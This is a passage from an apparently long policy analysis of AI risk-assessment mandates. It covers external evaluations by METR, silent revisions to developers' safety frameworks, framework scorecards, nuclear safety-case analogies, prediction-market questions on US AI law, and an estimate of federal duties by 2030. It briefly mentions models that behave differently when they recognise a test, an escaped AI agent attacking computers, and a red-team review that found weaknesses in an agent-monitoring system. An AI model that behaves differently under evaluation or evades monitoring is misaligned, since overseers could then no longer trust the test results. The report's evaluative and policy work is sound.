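Outside evaluators may have too little time or access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two reviews by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not query the model involved, and they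 had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Readers have reason to be wary when a model report says that "external experts tested the model" but doesn't give the number of days, the version tested and any access the developer refused.

Conflicts of interest are harder to spot. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have paid outside testers, and other developers disclose little about whether their testers are free to publish, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Such arrangements don't make the findings wrong, but a good report explains who had the final say over the text and whether any cuts affected the conclusions.

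An outside reviewer with enough access can find errors that readers would miss. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that an internal survey on use of the model had too small a sample and overly coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since, but would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. This is a reason to judge an assessment's evidence separately from its conclusion.

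Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good report explains how the testers checked for this and how much doubt remains.

Finally, developers can rewrite their thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published that August, left the thresholds out. The reported sequence doesn't prove that xAI removed them because Grok 4 had exceeded some of them.

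*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across successive versions of seven developers' frameworks to measure how often developers disclose such changes. For eight revisions, the developer had published some account of what it had changed. Those accounts did not make clear what had changed and in which direction for 64 per cent of the 392 material changes. On a looser test, which gave credit for mentioning the general kind of commitment, the figure was 30 per cent.

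Developers weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 75 per cent of the existing commitments that they changed materially. If the 173 new commitments also count as changes, the share falls to just under half. Developers were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. For example, Google DeepMind once used a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace to illustrate a threshold for accelerating AI research. It later replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

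Zhu used AI models to help classify the changes, and nobody else classified them independently. Other models mostly agreed with him on what had changed, but less on whether the developer had announced it, so the 64 per cent is approximate. Readers are better off comparing the old and new frameworks directly. It is also worth keeping a copy, because Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label or web address.

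### How frameworks and reports have scored

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, giving 25 per cent for a partial, underdeveloped answer and 50 for a structured approach with important gaps. They calculated a weighted average for each company.

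The averages ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A company that adopted the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most could improve considerably by copying their competitors. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.

These scores measure written commitments, so a company could score well with detailed promises that it breaks, or badly because it describes careful testing vaguely. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

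The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, looked at practice as well. Its panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel found that no company had run a trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and its outside tests finished after staff had already been using the model widely.

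| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Risk assessment grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | D- |

The two sets of framework results are similar but not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence. Its experts chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check how they reached a C rather than a B.

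Reports on individual models have large gaps too. Reed and colleagues checked the spring 2025 reports on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 against the 23 criteria in STREAM. At least one report fully met each of eight criteria, and at least one partly met each of another eight. None met the other seven, which included giving an example question and specifying what evidence would overturn the conclusions. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so typical ones were probably worse. However, all three came out before the Code of Practice and SB 53.

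None of these studies measures legal compliance. A company whose framework scored 18 per cent might still comply with SB 53, and a company that published a poor report might have sent a thorough one to the AI Office.

### What carries over from nuclear power

In some industries, the operator has to convince a regulator that a system is safe before using it. Operators often do this with a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. The operator maintains its safety case from the start of development until it decommissions the plant.

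US law applies a similar principle to experiments. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a company must file a safety analysis report and a security plan with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it builds and operates even a test reactor. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to satisfy a regulator before its own engineers used a powerful new model.

The burden of proof and a limit set by someone other than the developer could both carry over to AI fairly easily. Fellside chose its own limit on attacks, whereas a regulator would set it under a nuclear-style law. On-site inspection could carry over too. Charnock and colleagues point out that it is common in nuclear power, banking and meat production, and they recommend continuous access for evaluators inside AI developers, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The chief executives of Anthropic and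 OpenAI have promised to host evaluators in this way.

The calculations carry over less well to AI. Suppose a reactor's cooling pump fails once in 1,000 starts, and so does its backup. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million starts. Engineers can estimate these rates from long records of similar pumps, and can study events such as floods that might disable both at once. Fellside has no comparable record from which to estimate how often criminals will try to use Tarn. If it adds a second filter, it can't assume the two will fail independently, because a trick that gets past the first may well get past the second.

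In an AI safety case, a developer could argue that its model is incapable of serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would not attempt it. Fellside can't argue that Tarn is incapable of serious harm through hacking, because Tarn took control of 34 per cent of the test networks. Its case depends on safeguards that attackers will keep probing. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) expects that it will be hard for traditional safety cases to give nuclear regulators the certainty they need, even for AI used in the nuclear industry.

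Nuclear power and aviation also learned much from accidents. An accident at a test reactor mainly endangers the area around it, while an escaped AI agent can attack computers anywhere, so learning from AI accidents could do far more harm. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic nevertheless proposed a system modelled on US aviation regulation in June 2026, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Such a system could work before anyone can calculate the risks precisely, but the regulator would have to rely more on judgement and wide safety margins than an aviation regulator does.

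### Whether mandates help

Critics of mandatory assessment often start with the cost. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17 per cent to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the second figure to a 2021 paper, published three years before the final Act. Both estimates are for AI systems in general, and assessing a frontier model could easily cost more than €400,000. But for a company with annual revenue of €500 million, €400,000 is only 0.08 per cent of revenue.

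The burden could matter more for a start-up about to train its first frontier model. The Institute for Security and Technology compares audits and pre-release tests to a tollbooth at that stage. In August 2026 OpenAI called for SB 53 to go further, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that a stricter law might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. SB 53's revenue threshold mostly keeps the burden off start-ups.

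The evidence that these duties slow innovation is weaker. Neither the EU nor the states require approval before release, so for now the delay comes mainly from the work of complying. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that hosting evaluators takes staff away from other projects. A licensing law could cause much longer delays.

Two stronger objections are that required assessments can become box-ticking and that they can give false assurance. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions" where serious risks call for verified compliance. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, adds that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A customer might reasonably assume that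 the state has checked a developer's framework when no official has compared it with the developer's records.

There is some evidence of box-ticking. SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but Zhu found that they failed to clearly identify 60 per cent of changes before the law took effect and 67 per cent afterwards. There were only three revisions before and five after, so the rise means little, but there is no sign of improvement. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models. Those from companies that had signed the EU's Code averaged 27.6, and the rest averaged 26.3. Many of the non-signatories were research labs and companies that adapt others' models, so this comparison is weak evidence about frontier risk assessments.

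Defenders of mandates can point out that some companies have not kept their voluntary promises. At least six companies that committed at the Seoul summit to publishing a framework had not done so by late 2025, according to Stelling and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as beginning to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

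Legal deadlines may have put some pressure on laggards. The institute reports that five companies, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. Mistral signed the Code but still came last in the index. The index relies mainly on public evidence from before the Commission could impose fines, so it can't show whether Mistral's private reports are better or whether enforcement will improve them.

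A mandate could also make assessments easier to compare. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used versions of the same virology test in 2025, but only Google DeepMind gave error ranges, and only the other two gave human scores. A law could require both, but SB 53 does not, so reports under it may remain almost as hard to compare as voluntary ones.

The best evidence that assessments can give early warning comes from METR's three-week review at Anthropic, which found weaknesses the company did not know about. Anthropic had agreed to that review, but a mandate would matter most at a developer that would refuse such a review. It would help there only if it required testing by outsiders with enough access, and even Illinois's audit requirement does not clearly require such testing.

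On this evidence, mandates are worth having because voluntary promises have been easy to weaken, but a duty to publish does little by itself to make an assessment better. Some improvements would take little work. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and state whether the change strengthens or weakens it. A developer already has the old and new versions of its framework, and Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest.

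## What forecasters have predicted and how their questions resolve

Forecasters have put the chance of a new US rule on AI safety as low as 1 per cent and as high as 82 per cent. Their actual disagreement is smaller than that range, because they were answering different questions. Each question has *resolution criteria*, the written rules that decide whether the answer is yes or no. Two questions with almost the same title can have different criteria, so the same event can make the answer yes for one and no for the other.

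Metaculus combines probabilities that its users submit without betting. On Polymarket and Kalshi, people bet real money, so a share that costs 21 cents and pays $1 if the answer is yes implies a probability of about 21 per cent. Manifold works similarly but uses play money.

### What counts as a yes

By July 2026, 820 people had answered Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, and their combined forecast was a 21 per cent chance of either in 2026. The question can resolve yes on an executive order alone, without Congress passing a law. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* covered the period before 2026 and excluded executive orders. Its final forecast was 1 per cent, and it resolved no. A Kalshi contract counted only actions by the President. According to Octagon AI (2026), traders in May gave a 55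 per cent chance that by the end of the year he would set up a federal review of models before their release.

How these questions resolve depends just as much on what the rule must require. If Congress enacted a word-for-word copy of California's SB 53, it should count for both Metaculus and RAND, because it would place binding safety duties on AI developers, but it would probably not count on Polymarket. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* reproduces Polymarket's rules, under which a statute must ban certain AI systems, limit how developers train them, restrict their use or require human oversight. Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION* has similar terms, but lists limits on foreign trade instead of human oversight. A law that barred chatbots from serving bank customers would count on both Polymarket and Kalshi, even if it did not require developers to assess anything.

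Polymarket's price for such a law was 9 per cent in early June 2026. Kalshi's was 32 per cent in March, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*. Both prices are weak evidence about whether risk assessment will become mandatory.

A law can also pass long before it binds anyone. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 35 per cent chance that the US would enact, issue or adopt a rule mandating safety checks before 20 January 2029, when President Trump's term ends (Metaculus, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025). If the President signed the SAFE AI Act in December 2028, that would presumably count, although most of its measures would not start until 2030. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025), by contrast, requires the government to have that power before 2028. Eighteen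 forecasters put the chance of that at 10 per cent in June 2025.

State laws do not count toward a "yes" on the federal questions. Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026) excludes SB 53 by name. A forecaster could therefore be right to give a very low probability even though three states have already enacted laws that require catastrophic risk assessments.

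The highest figure, 82 per cent, comes from Manifold's *Will the US implement testing and evaluation requirements for frontier AI models*. Only six people had traded on it, with 100 units of play money behind the market. To count, the policy must also mandate independent audits, which the title doesn't mention. Almost any federal policy that met these criteria by 2028 would also count as a mandatory safety check before January 2029, which Metaculus forecasters had put at 35 per cent. The two figures were taken six months apart, but nothing that happened in between explains so large a gap. Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* had 21 traders and stood at 49 per cent, which also seems much too high next to the 10 per cent for a formal veto.

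| Source | Legal form that counts | What it must do | Deadline | Date and forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Federal statute or executive order | Impose any new safety requirement based on a model's general capability | End of 2026 | July 2026; 820 | 21% |
| Metaculus | Federal law, regulation or executive order | Mandate safety checks | 20 January 2029 | August 2025 | 35% |
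| Metaculus | Any formal federal power | Let the government veto deployment | Before 2028 | June 2025; 18 | 10% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Federal statute | Impose binding requirements specific to AI | Before 2026 | Final forecast | 1%; resolved no |
| Manifold | Any US policy | Require testing and independent audits | By 2028 | February 2026; 6 | 82% |
| Manifold | Any US policy | Require a licence to develop frontier models | By 2028 | February 2026; 21 | 49% |
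| Manifold | Federal statute or final agency rule | Impose requirements on models with advanced hacking or biological capabilities | End of 2026 | June 2026; 7 | 35% |
| Polymarket, from ClearMarket | Federal statute | Ban AI systems, limit their training or use, or require human oversight | End of 2026 | June 2026 | 9% |
| Kalshi, from Solflare | Federal statute | Ban AI products, or limit their training, use or foreign trade | End of 2026 | March 2026 | 32% |
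| Kalshi, from Octagon AI | Presidential action | Set up a federal review of models before release | End of 2026 | May 2026 | 55% |

All these forecasts were made before the November 2026 elections. The results should make little difference to the questions that end in December, but the figures for 2028 and 2029 are out of date because Democrats are about to control Congress.

### The expert panel on restricted releases

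The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included a question on when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 per cent chance by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave 25 per cent by 2028 and 75 per cent by 2034. Those dates describe how uncertain the median expert was about the timing, not how far the experts disagreed with one another. They imply that if no government has acted by 2028, the chance that one will do so by 2030 is one in three:

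(50 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) = 33 per cent

Forecasters who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They saw the European Commission's powers under Article 93 of the AI Act as the earliest plausible trigger. Those who expected a later restriction argued that companies' own restraint makes government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

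Two days after the survey closed, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models. GPT-5.6 is a harder case, because OpenAI limited its release at officials' request. If that request counts as a restriction, the event that the median expert expected around 2030 happened within weeks of the survey. The institute said it would monitor news about GPT-5.6, so its criteria apparently did not settle whether the case counts.

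This question could resolve yes without any new law. The Commission could restrict a model under the current AI Act, and the export controls also relied on existing powers. Congress could also require every frontier developer to assess catastrophic risk without restricting any releases. The 50 per cent therefore can't be used as an estimate of the chance of new assessment duties.

Another forecast from the same wave may be more useful for predicting new laws, because some panellists expected warning events to lead to protective mandates. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it occurs, would come by 2035, which implies a chance of about 31 per cent by then (0.62 × 0.50).

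### Applying two sets of criteria to the June order and the accord

Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* reproduces the criteria for the Metaculus question on 2026. The question resolves Yes only if the federal government enacts a law or executive order that imposes at least one new safety requirement on a private company that develops or deploys AI. Requirements for risk assessments, evaluations, incident reports or access controls qualify only if they depend on a model's general capability rather than a specific application.

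The executive order of 2 June was issued in the right year, but it doesn't meet the question's criteria because it "doesn't compel AI companies to share information about their latest models" (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Even if the order had made sharing compulsory, people might have disputed whether it qualified, because it sorts models by their hacking ability, which may not count as a *general* capability.

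The White House accord looks more like a safety requirement, but it doesn't qualify because it is neither a law nor an executive order. The President signed an executive order on the same day, but it places no requirements on developers. If that order had made the accord's terms binding, the answer would probably have been yes.

The export controls of 12 June, the toughest federal action against a developer in 2026, probably don't count toward the Metaculus question either, because the Commerce Department imposed them under existing law.

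A Polymarket question from the same period had looser criteria, which the tracking site Struct reproduces. It would resolve Yes if the President took an executive action by 30 June that created, authorised or directed a federal process for reviewing the public release of new AI models. A process that covered only selected models would count, and the criteria did not require participation to be mandatory for companies.

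There is a good case that the June order qualified. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes it as establishing the first federal review framework for frontier AI. However, the order lets officials examine a model before release but does not ask them to decide whether the company should release it. The day after the signing, a "yes" share still cost only about 25 cents, so traders were mostly betting that the order would not count, even though it was the kind of event the question seemed to be about.

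The accord came three months after this question's deadline, and it would not have met the question's criteria anyway because it includes no government review of releases.

An earlier version of the question covered the period to 31 May, and 668 people had traded on it, according to Struct. Its price ended close to zero. The President signed the order on 2 June, after that period ended, so those traders avoided this problem.

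### How earlier forecasts turned out

The clearest errors were overestimates. In Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*, 25 forecasters gave a 65 per cent chance in January 2025 that a bill would pass before 2026. By August the figure had fallen to 5 per cent, and RAND's similar question resolved no. A common scoring method squares the error, so lower is better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 65 per cent scores 0.42 (0.65²), while an uninformed forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25.

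Forecasters had made a similar mistake about security. In October 2024, Metaculus users answering will_aldred and Lawrence's *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models* gave such a law a 54 per cent chance of passing before 2026. RAND's result suggests that this was also too high. They gave the same law an 83 per cent chance of passing before 2030, and gave mandatory evaluations of catastrophic risk by accredited bodies a 60 per cent chance before 2035. Those two forecasts could still prove right, but Metaculus users had already overestimated how soon Congress would act.

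Low forecasts have been more accurate, though many were easy to make. Polymarket's question on an AI safety bill in 2025 resolved no, as Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* records, and Struct shows that yes shares last sold for a tenth of a cent. RAND's 1 per cent was also a final forecast. By the time of these final forecasts, anyone who followed the news could see that no bill was about to pass. Such results don't show that forecasters can predict what Congress will do two or three years ahead.

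Forecasts that were clearly too low are harder to find. The 10 per cent forecast for a formal veto is still open, and it may well have been reasonable on its exact terms. But the government intervened over Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6 about a year after the forecast, so anyone who read it as the chance that Washington would interfere with a release would have been badly misled. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the industry, came closer when it predicted an executive order against state AI laws. President Trump signed one in December 2025, although it does not cancel any state law by itself.

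Prices in these markets can also move a long way for little reason. Polymarket's question on a safety bill before 2027 stood at 30 per cent in mid-May 2026, with only about $1,900 available to trade against, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*. The price had fallen to 13 per cent by 30 May, according to Miller's (2026) *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*, and to 9 per cent four days later, though no bill had passed or failed in the meantime.

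Kalshi's contract on a federal review jumped from 37 to 66 per cent on 5 May and fell back to 48 per cent the next day. Octagon AI cites CAISI's new testing agreements as a reason for both the rise and the fall. On Manifold, an account that appears to be a bot switched sides on the 2026 question after an AI model gave it an estimate of 45 per cent, compared with its own earlier estimate of 12 per cent.

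The Metaculus figure of 21 per cent deserves more weight because hundreds of people contributed to it and its criteria are fairly clear, but it is five months old. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the elections. With less than four weeks of the year left, a yes resolution would almost certainly require a new executive order that binds developers, so the probability should now be far below 21 per cent.

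This record is a reason to lower any forecast with a later deadline that depends on Congress acting quickly. But the record is short, and the failed forecasts were not independent, since nearly all of them depended on the same Congress passing legislation in 2025. The 35 per cent forecast for mandatory safety checks by January 2029 was also made before Mythos, the Hugging Face breach and the change of control in Congress, so it could be too low even if the same forecasters were too optimistic about 2025.

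## How likely new duties are by 2030

There is about a 50 per cent chance that, before 1 January 2030, the United States will enact a federal statute requiring frontier developers to assess severe risks. There is about a 20 per cent chance that a binding executive order or agency rule will impose the same duty by then without a new statute. The EU's duty to assess systemic risk has about a 95 per cent chance of still being in force on that date.

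A statute counts here if the president has signed it, or Congress has overridden a veto, by 31 December 2029. It must also require at least the largest frontier developers to assess the risk of severe harm in writing, or to hire someone to do so. A federal copy of California's SB 53 would count, even if its duties started in 2031. A law that only required developers to give their models to government testers would not count, nor would a duty that applied only to defence contractors. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes proposed reporting requirements limited to defence contractors, which a developer could avoid by not selling to the Pentagon.

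### The arithmetic

Congress has two windows in which to act: the two-year Congress that begins in January 2027, and the first year after the 2028 election. If the chance were 30 per cent in each window, the chance of a law by 2030 would be:

1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51 per cent

The figure for 2029 has to be the chance of a law if none has passed by then. The table breaks each window into steps. A "must-pass" law, such as the defence bill, is one that Congress enacts almost every year and that members attach unrelated measures to.

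| Input | 2027–2028 | 2029, if there is no law yet |
|---|---|---|
| A separate bill passes both chambers | 40% | 35% |
| The president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | 45% | 80% |
| A separate bill therefore becomes law | 18% | 28% |
| If not, a must-pass law carries the duty | 10% | 5% |
| Any law in the window | 26% | 32% |

For 2027–2028, the last row is 1 − (0.82 × 0.90). Combining the two windows gives 1 − (0.74 × 0.68), or about 50 per cent. All the inputs are judgements, some much better supported than others.

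### Whether a bill can pass in 2027–2028

After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and an estimated 259 of the 435 House seats, according to Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* They could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes even if 41 Democrats voted against it. Some Democrats had already wanted to delay the September recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported.

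The Senate is harder because it normally takes 60 senators to end debate and force a vote, so Democrats need four Republicans. Josh Hawley is an obvious candidate, since he has sponsored a testing bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that the Republican leader, John Thune, was working on an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. That bill builds on one that a Senate committee approved in 2024, which would have required risk assessments for AI in areas such as critical infrastructure and criminal justice.

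The two sides may not agree on preemption, though. Many Republicans want a federal law to replace state laws, but Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes replacing them with a weak federal standard. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three main frontier bills overrides stronger state laws.

Congress has passed some recent technology bills and let others with wide support fail. In 2022 a House committee approved a broad privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the floor. In 2024 the Senate passed a bill on children's online safety by 91 votes to 3, but House leaders let it lapse. The bills that became law were mostly narrower or had industry support. In 2025 Congress passed a law against non-consensual intimate images and another on stablecoins (digital currencies tied to the dollar), which much of the cryptocurrency industry wanted. A duty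 on perhaps ten frontier developers is narrower than a privacy law, but some of those developers are among the richest companies in the world.

### What a serious incident would change

Big bipartisan laws now pass most often in response to crises, as Solender points out. Drug regulation is a close parallel. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to tighten it was making little progress in 1962 when Americans learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad. Within three months, Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove a drug worked before selling it.

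More recently, a ransomware attack in May 2021 shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel pipeline. Ten months later, Congress used a large spending law to require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. But a big incident does not guarantee a broad new duty. After the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax exposed the data of about 147 million people, Congress required free credit freezes but did not impose a general duty to protect data.

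The Hugging Face breach has already influenced the frontier bills. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the act because of the breach. The breach did not lead to a vote, probably in part because nobody was hurt. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied a 31 per cent chance of a major AI-driven disaster by 2035. If that risk is spread evenly over the period, the chance by the end of 2029 is roughly one in eight. Smaller incidents that still frighten legislators are much more likely.

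### Public opinion and election spending

In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, the administration's main argument against regulation.

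These numbers make a vote for a safety bill fairly easy to defend to constituents. They are weaker evidence that Congress will pass one, because it could claim to have responded to voters' concerns about AI by passing laws on jobs and electricity prices, without requiring risk assessments. About as many people wanted the government to protect workers, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), 42 per cent of registered voters called limits on building data centres very important or their most important issue.

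The AI industry's election spending achieved little in 2026. Super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, put $79 million of AI money into 68 House and Senate races (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. It spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. Its rival, Public First, has substantial backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Most of the Republicans either side supported in close races also lost.

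Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for the House after Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry could remove a particular opponent without getting a friendlier nominee. It could still have more success lobbying over the wording of a bill, where voters pay less attention. However, the companies do not all want the same thing.

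This evidence supports a probability of about 40 per cent that a bill will pass both chambers. Supporters could get enough votes and the public is sympathetic, but the dispute over preemption is a real obstacle and Congress has a poor record of passing broad technology laws. Stevenson also quotes Casey Burgat, a specialist on Congress at George Washington University, who sees little room for bipartisan lawmaking and expects Democrats to concentrate on investigations.

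### Whether the president would sign

In July President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that Congress should raise the testing centre's budget to $100 million a year, according to Steidler's *Beware of Today’s Executive Order on AI Vanishing Without Legislation*. In September Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The day before, he had conceded that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Two weeks later he signed an accord that acknowledges its steps might become law over time.

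A duty to assess risk could also come out of a bargain over state AI laws. The President wants Congress to override those laws, which it will not do without a concession while Democrats control both chambers. He might accept such a duty in exchange, particularly if it mostly repeats what the accord's signatories have promised.

If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which means 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if every Democrat votes in favour. Sarah Binder of the Brookings Institution told Newsweek that a bill moderate enough to win four Republican senators might attract a dozen or more, which would be enough in the Senate. But Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes of his first term, and members who vote for a bill often decline to override a veto by a president of their own party.

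The 45 per cent estimate mostly reflects the chance of a bargain. The estimate would be lower for a strong bill that Democrats passed with exactly four Republican votes, and higher for a weak bill that preempted state laws.

### The defence bill

Congress overrode one veto in Trump's first term, that of a defence bill containing the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, but Congress was not prepared to go without a defence bill. The override is a useful precedent, although the Act coordinated research and put no duties on companies.

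The defense authorization bill can include provisions on almost any subject. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes divisions on water projects, forests and the State Department. Congress will probably write two more of these bills before the end of 2028, and Democrats will chair the committees that draft them.

However, leaders of both parties usually have to agree on what goes into these bills, and they tend to drop anything that threatens passage. In December 2025 they kept out a clause that would have blocked state AI laws. A duty on frontier developers would also need their agreement, so a 10 per cent chance seems reasonable for the two bills together. The chance would be higher for a modest reporting duty that already had support in both parties.

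### What would be different in 2029

A new president takes office on 20 January 2029. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a bill passed in 2029 would reach a Democrat, who would almost certainly sign it, and a 40 per cent chance that it would reach a Republican, who would sign it a little more than half the time:

(0.60 × 0.97) + (0.40 × 0.55) = 80 per cent

Vice President JD Vance, a possible Republican candidate, said AI companies' calls for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse", because he suspects large firms want rules that keep out smaller ones. Gavin Newsom, a possible Democratic candidate, signed SB 53 but had vetoed an earlier, stronger bill. Neither man's record suggests he would make a demanding federal law his top priority.

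Time is the main constraint. President Obama took office in January 2009 with large majorities, made health care his priority, and signed the Affordable Care Act in March 2010. An AI law that moved at the same speed would miss the deadline by almost three months. Congress would have several finished bills to start from, and three more years of AI progress would make the subject harder to postpone. But if the previous Congress had failed to pass a law, that would be some evidence that the disagreement was hard to settle. These considerations support a 35 per cent chance of passage, and a 5 per cent chance for the single defence bill due that year.

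### How the total moves

| Change to the inputs | Chance of a law by 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Passage in 2027–2028 is 20% instead of 40% | 44% |
| Passage in 2027–2028 is 60% | 55% |
| Signature or override in 2027–2028 is 20% instead of 45% | 43% |
| Signature or override in 2027–2028 is 70% | 56% |
| Passage in 2029 is 15% instead of 35% | 38% |
| Passage in 2029 is 55% | 61% |
| No must-pass law carries the duty in either window | 41% |
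| A serious incident in 2027 raises that window's three inputs to 75%, 70% and 25% | 76% |

The President's opposition affects the total probability less than the chance of passage in 2029 does, because his term ends almost a year before the deadline. The estimate for passage in 2029 also has the least evidence behind it. The total would be near 20 per cent if every doubtful input were low and about 75 per cent if they were all high. Most published forecasts are below 50 per cent, but they had earlier deadlines or were made before the election.

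### A binding rule without a new statute

President Trump said in September that the government already has "tremendous" power over AI companies. He has used it case by case, through export controls and requests to individual developers, and has shown no interest in a general duty to assess risk. The chance that he will impose one before he leaves office is perhaps 8 per cent.

A successor could act quickly. A Democratic president might bring back the 2023 reporting order within weeks, if Congress had renewed the Defense Production Act. But that order only required developers to report test results, so it would not count unless the new version also made them judge the risk. Allowing 13 per cent for 2029 gives:

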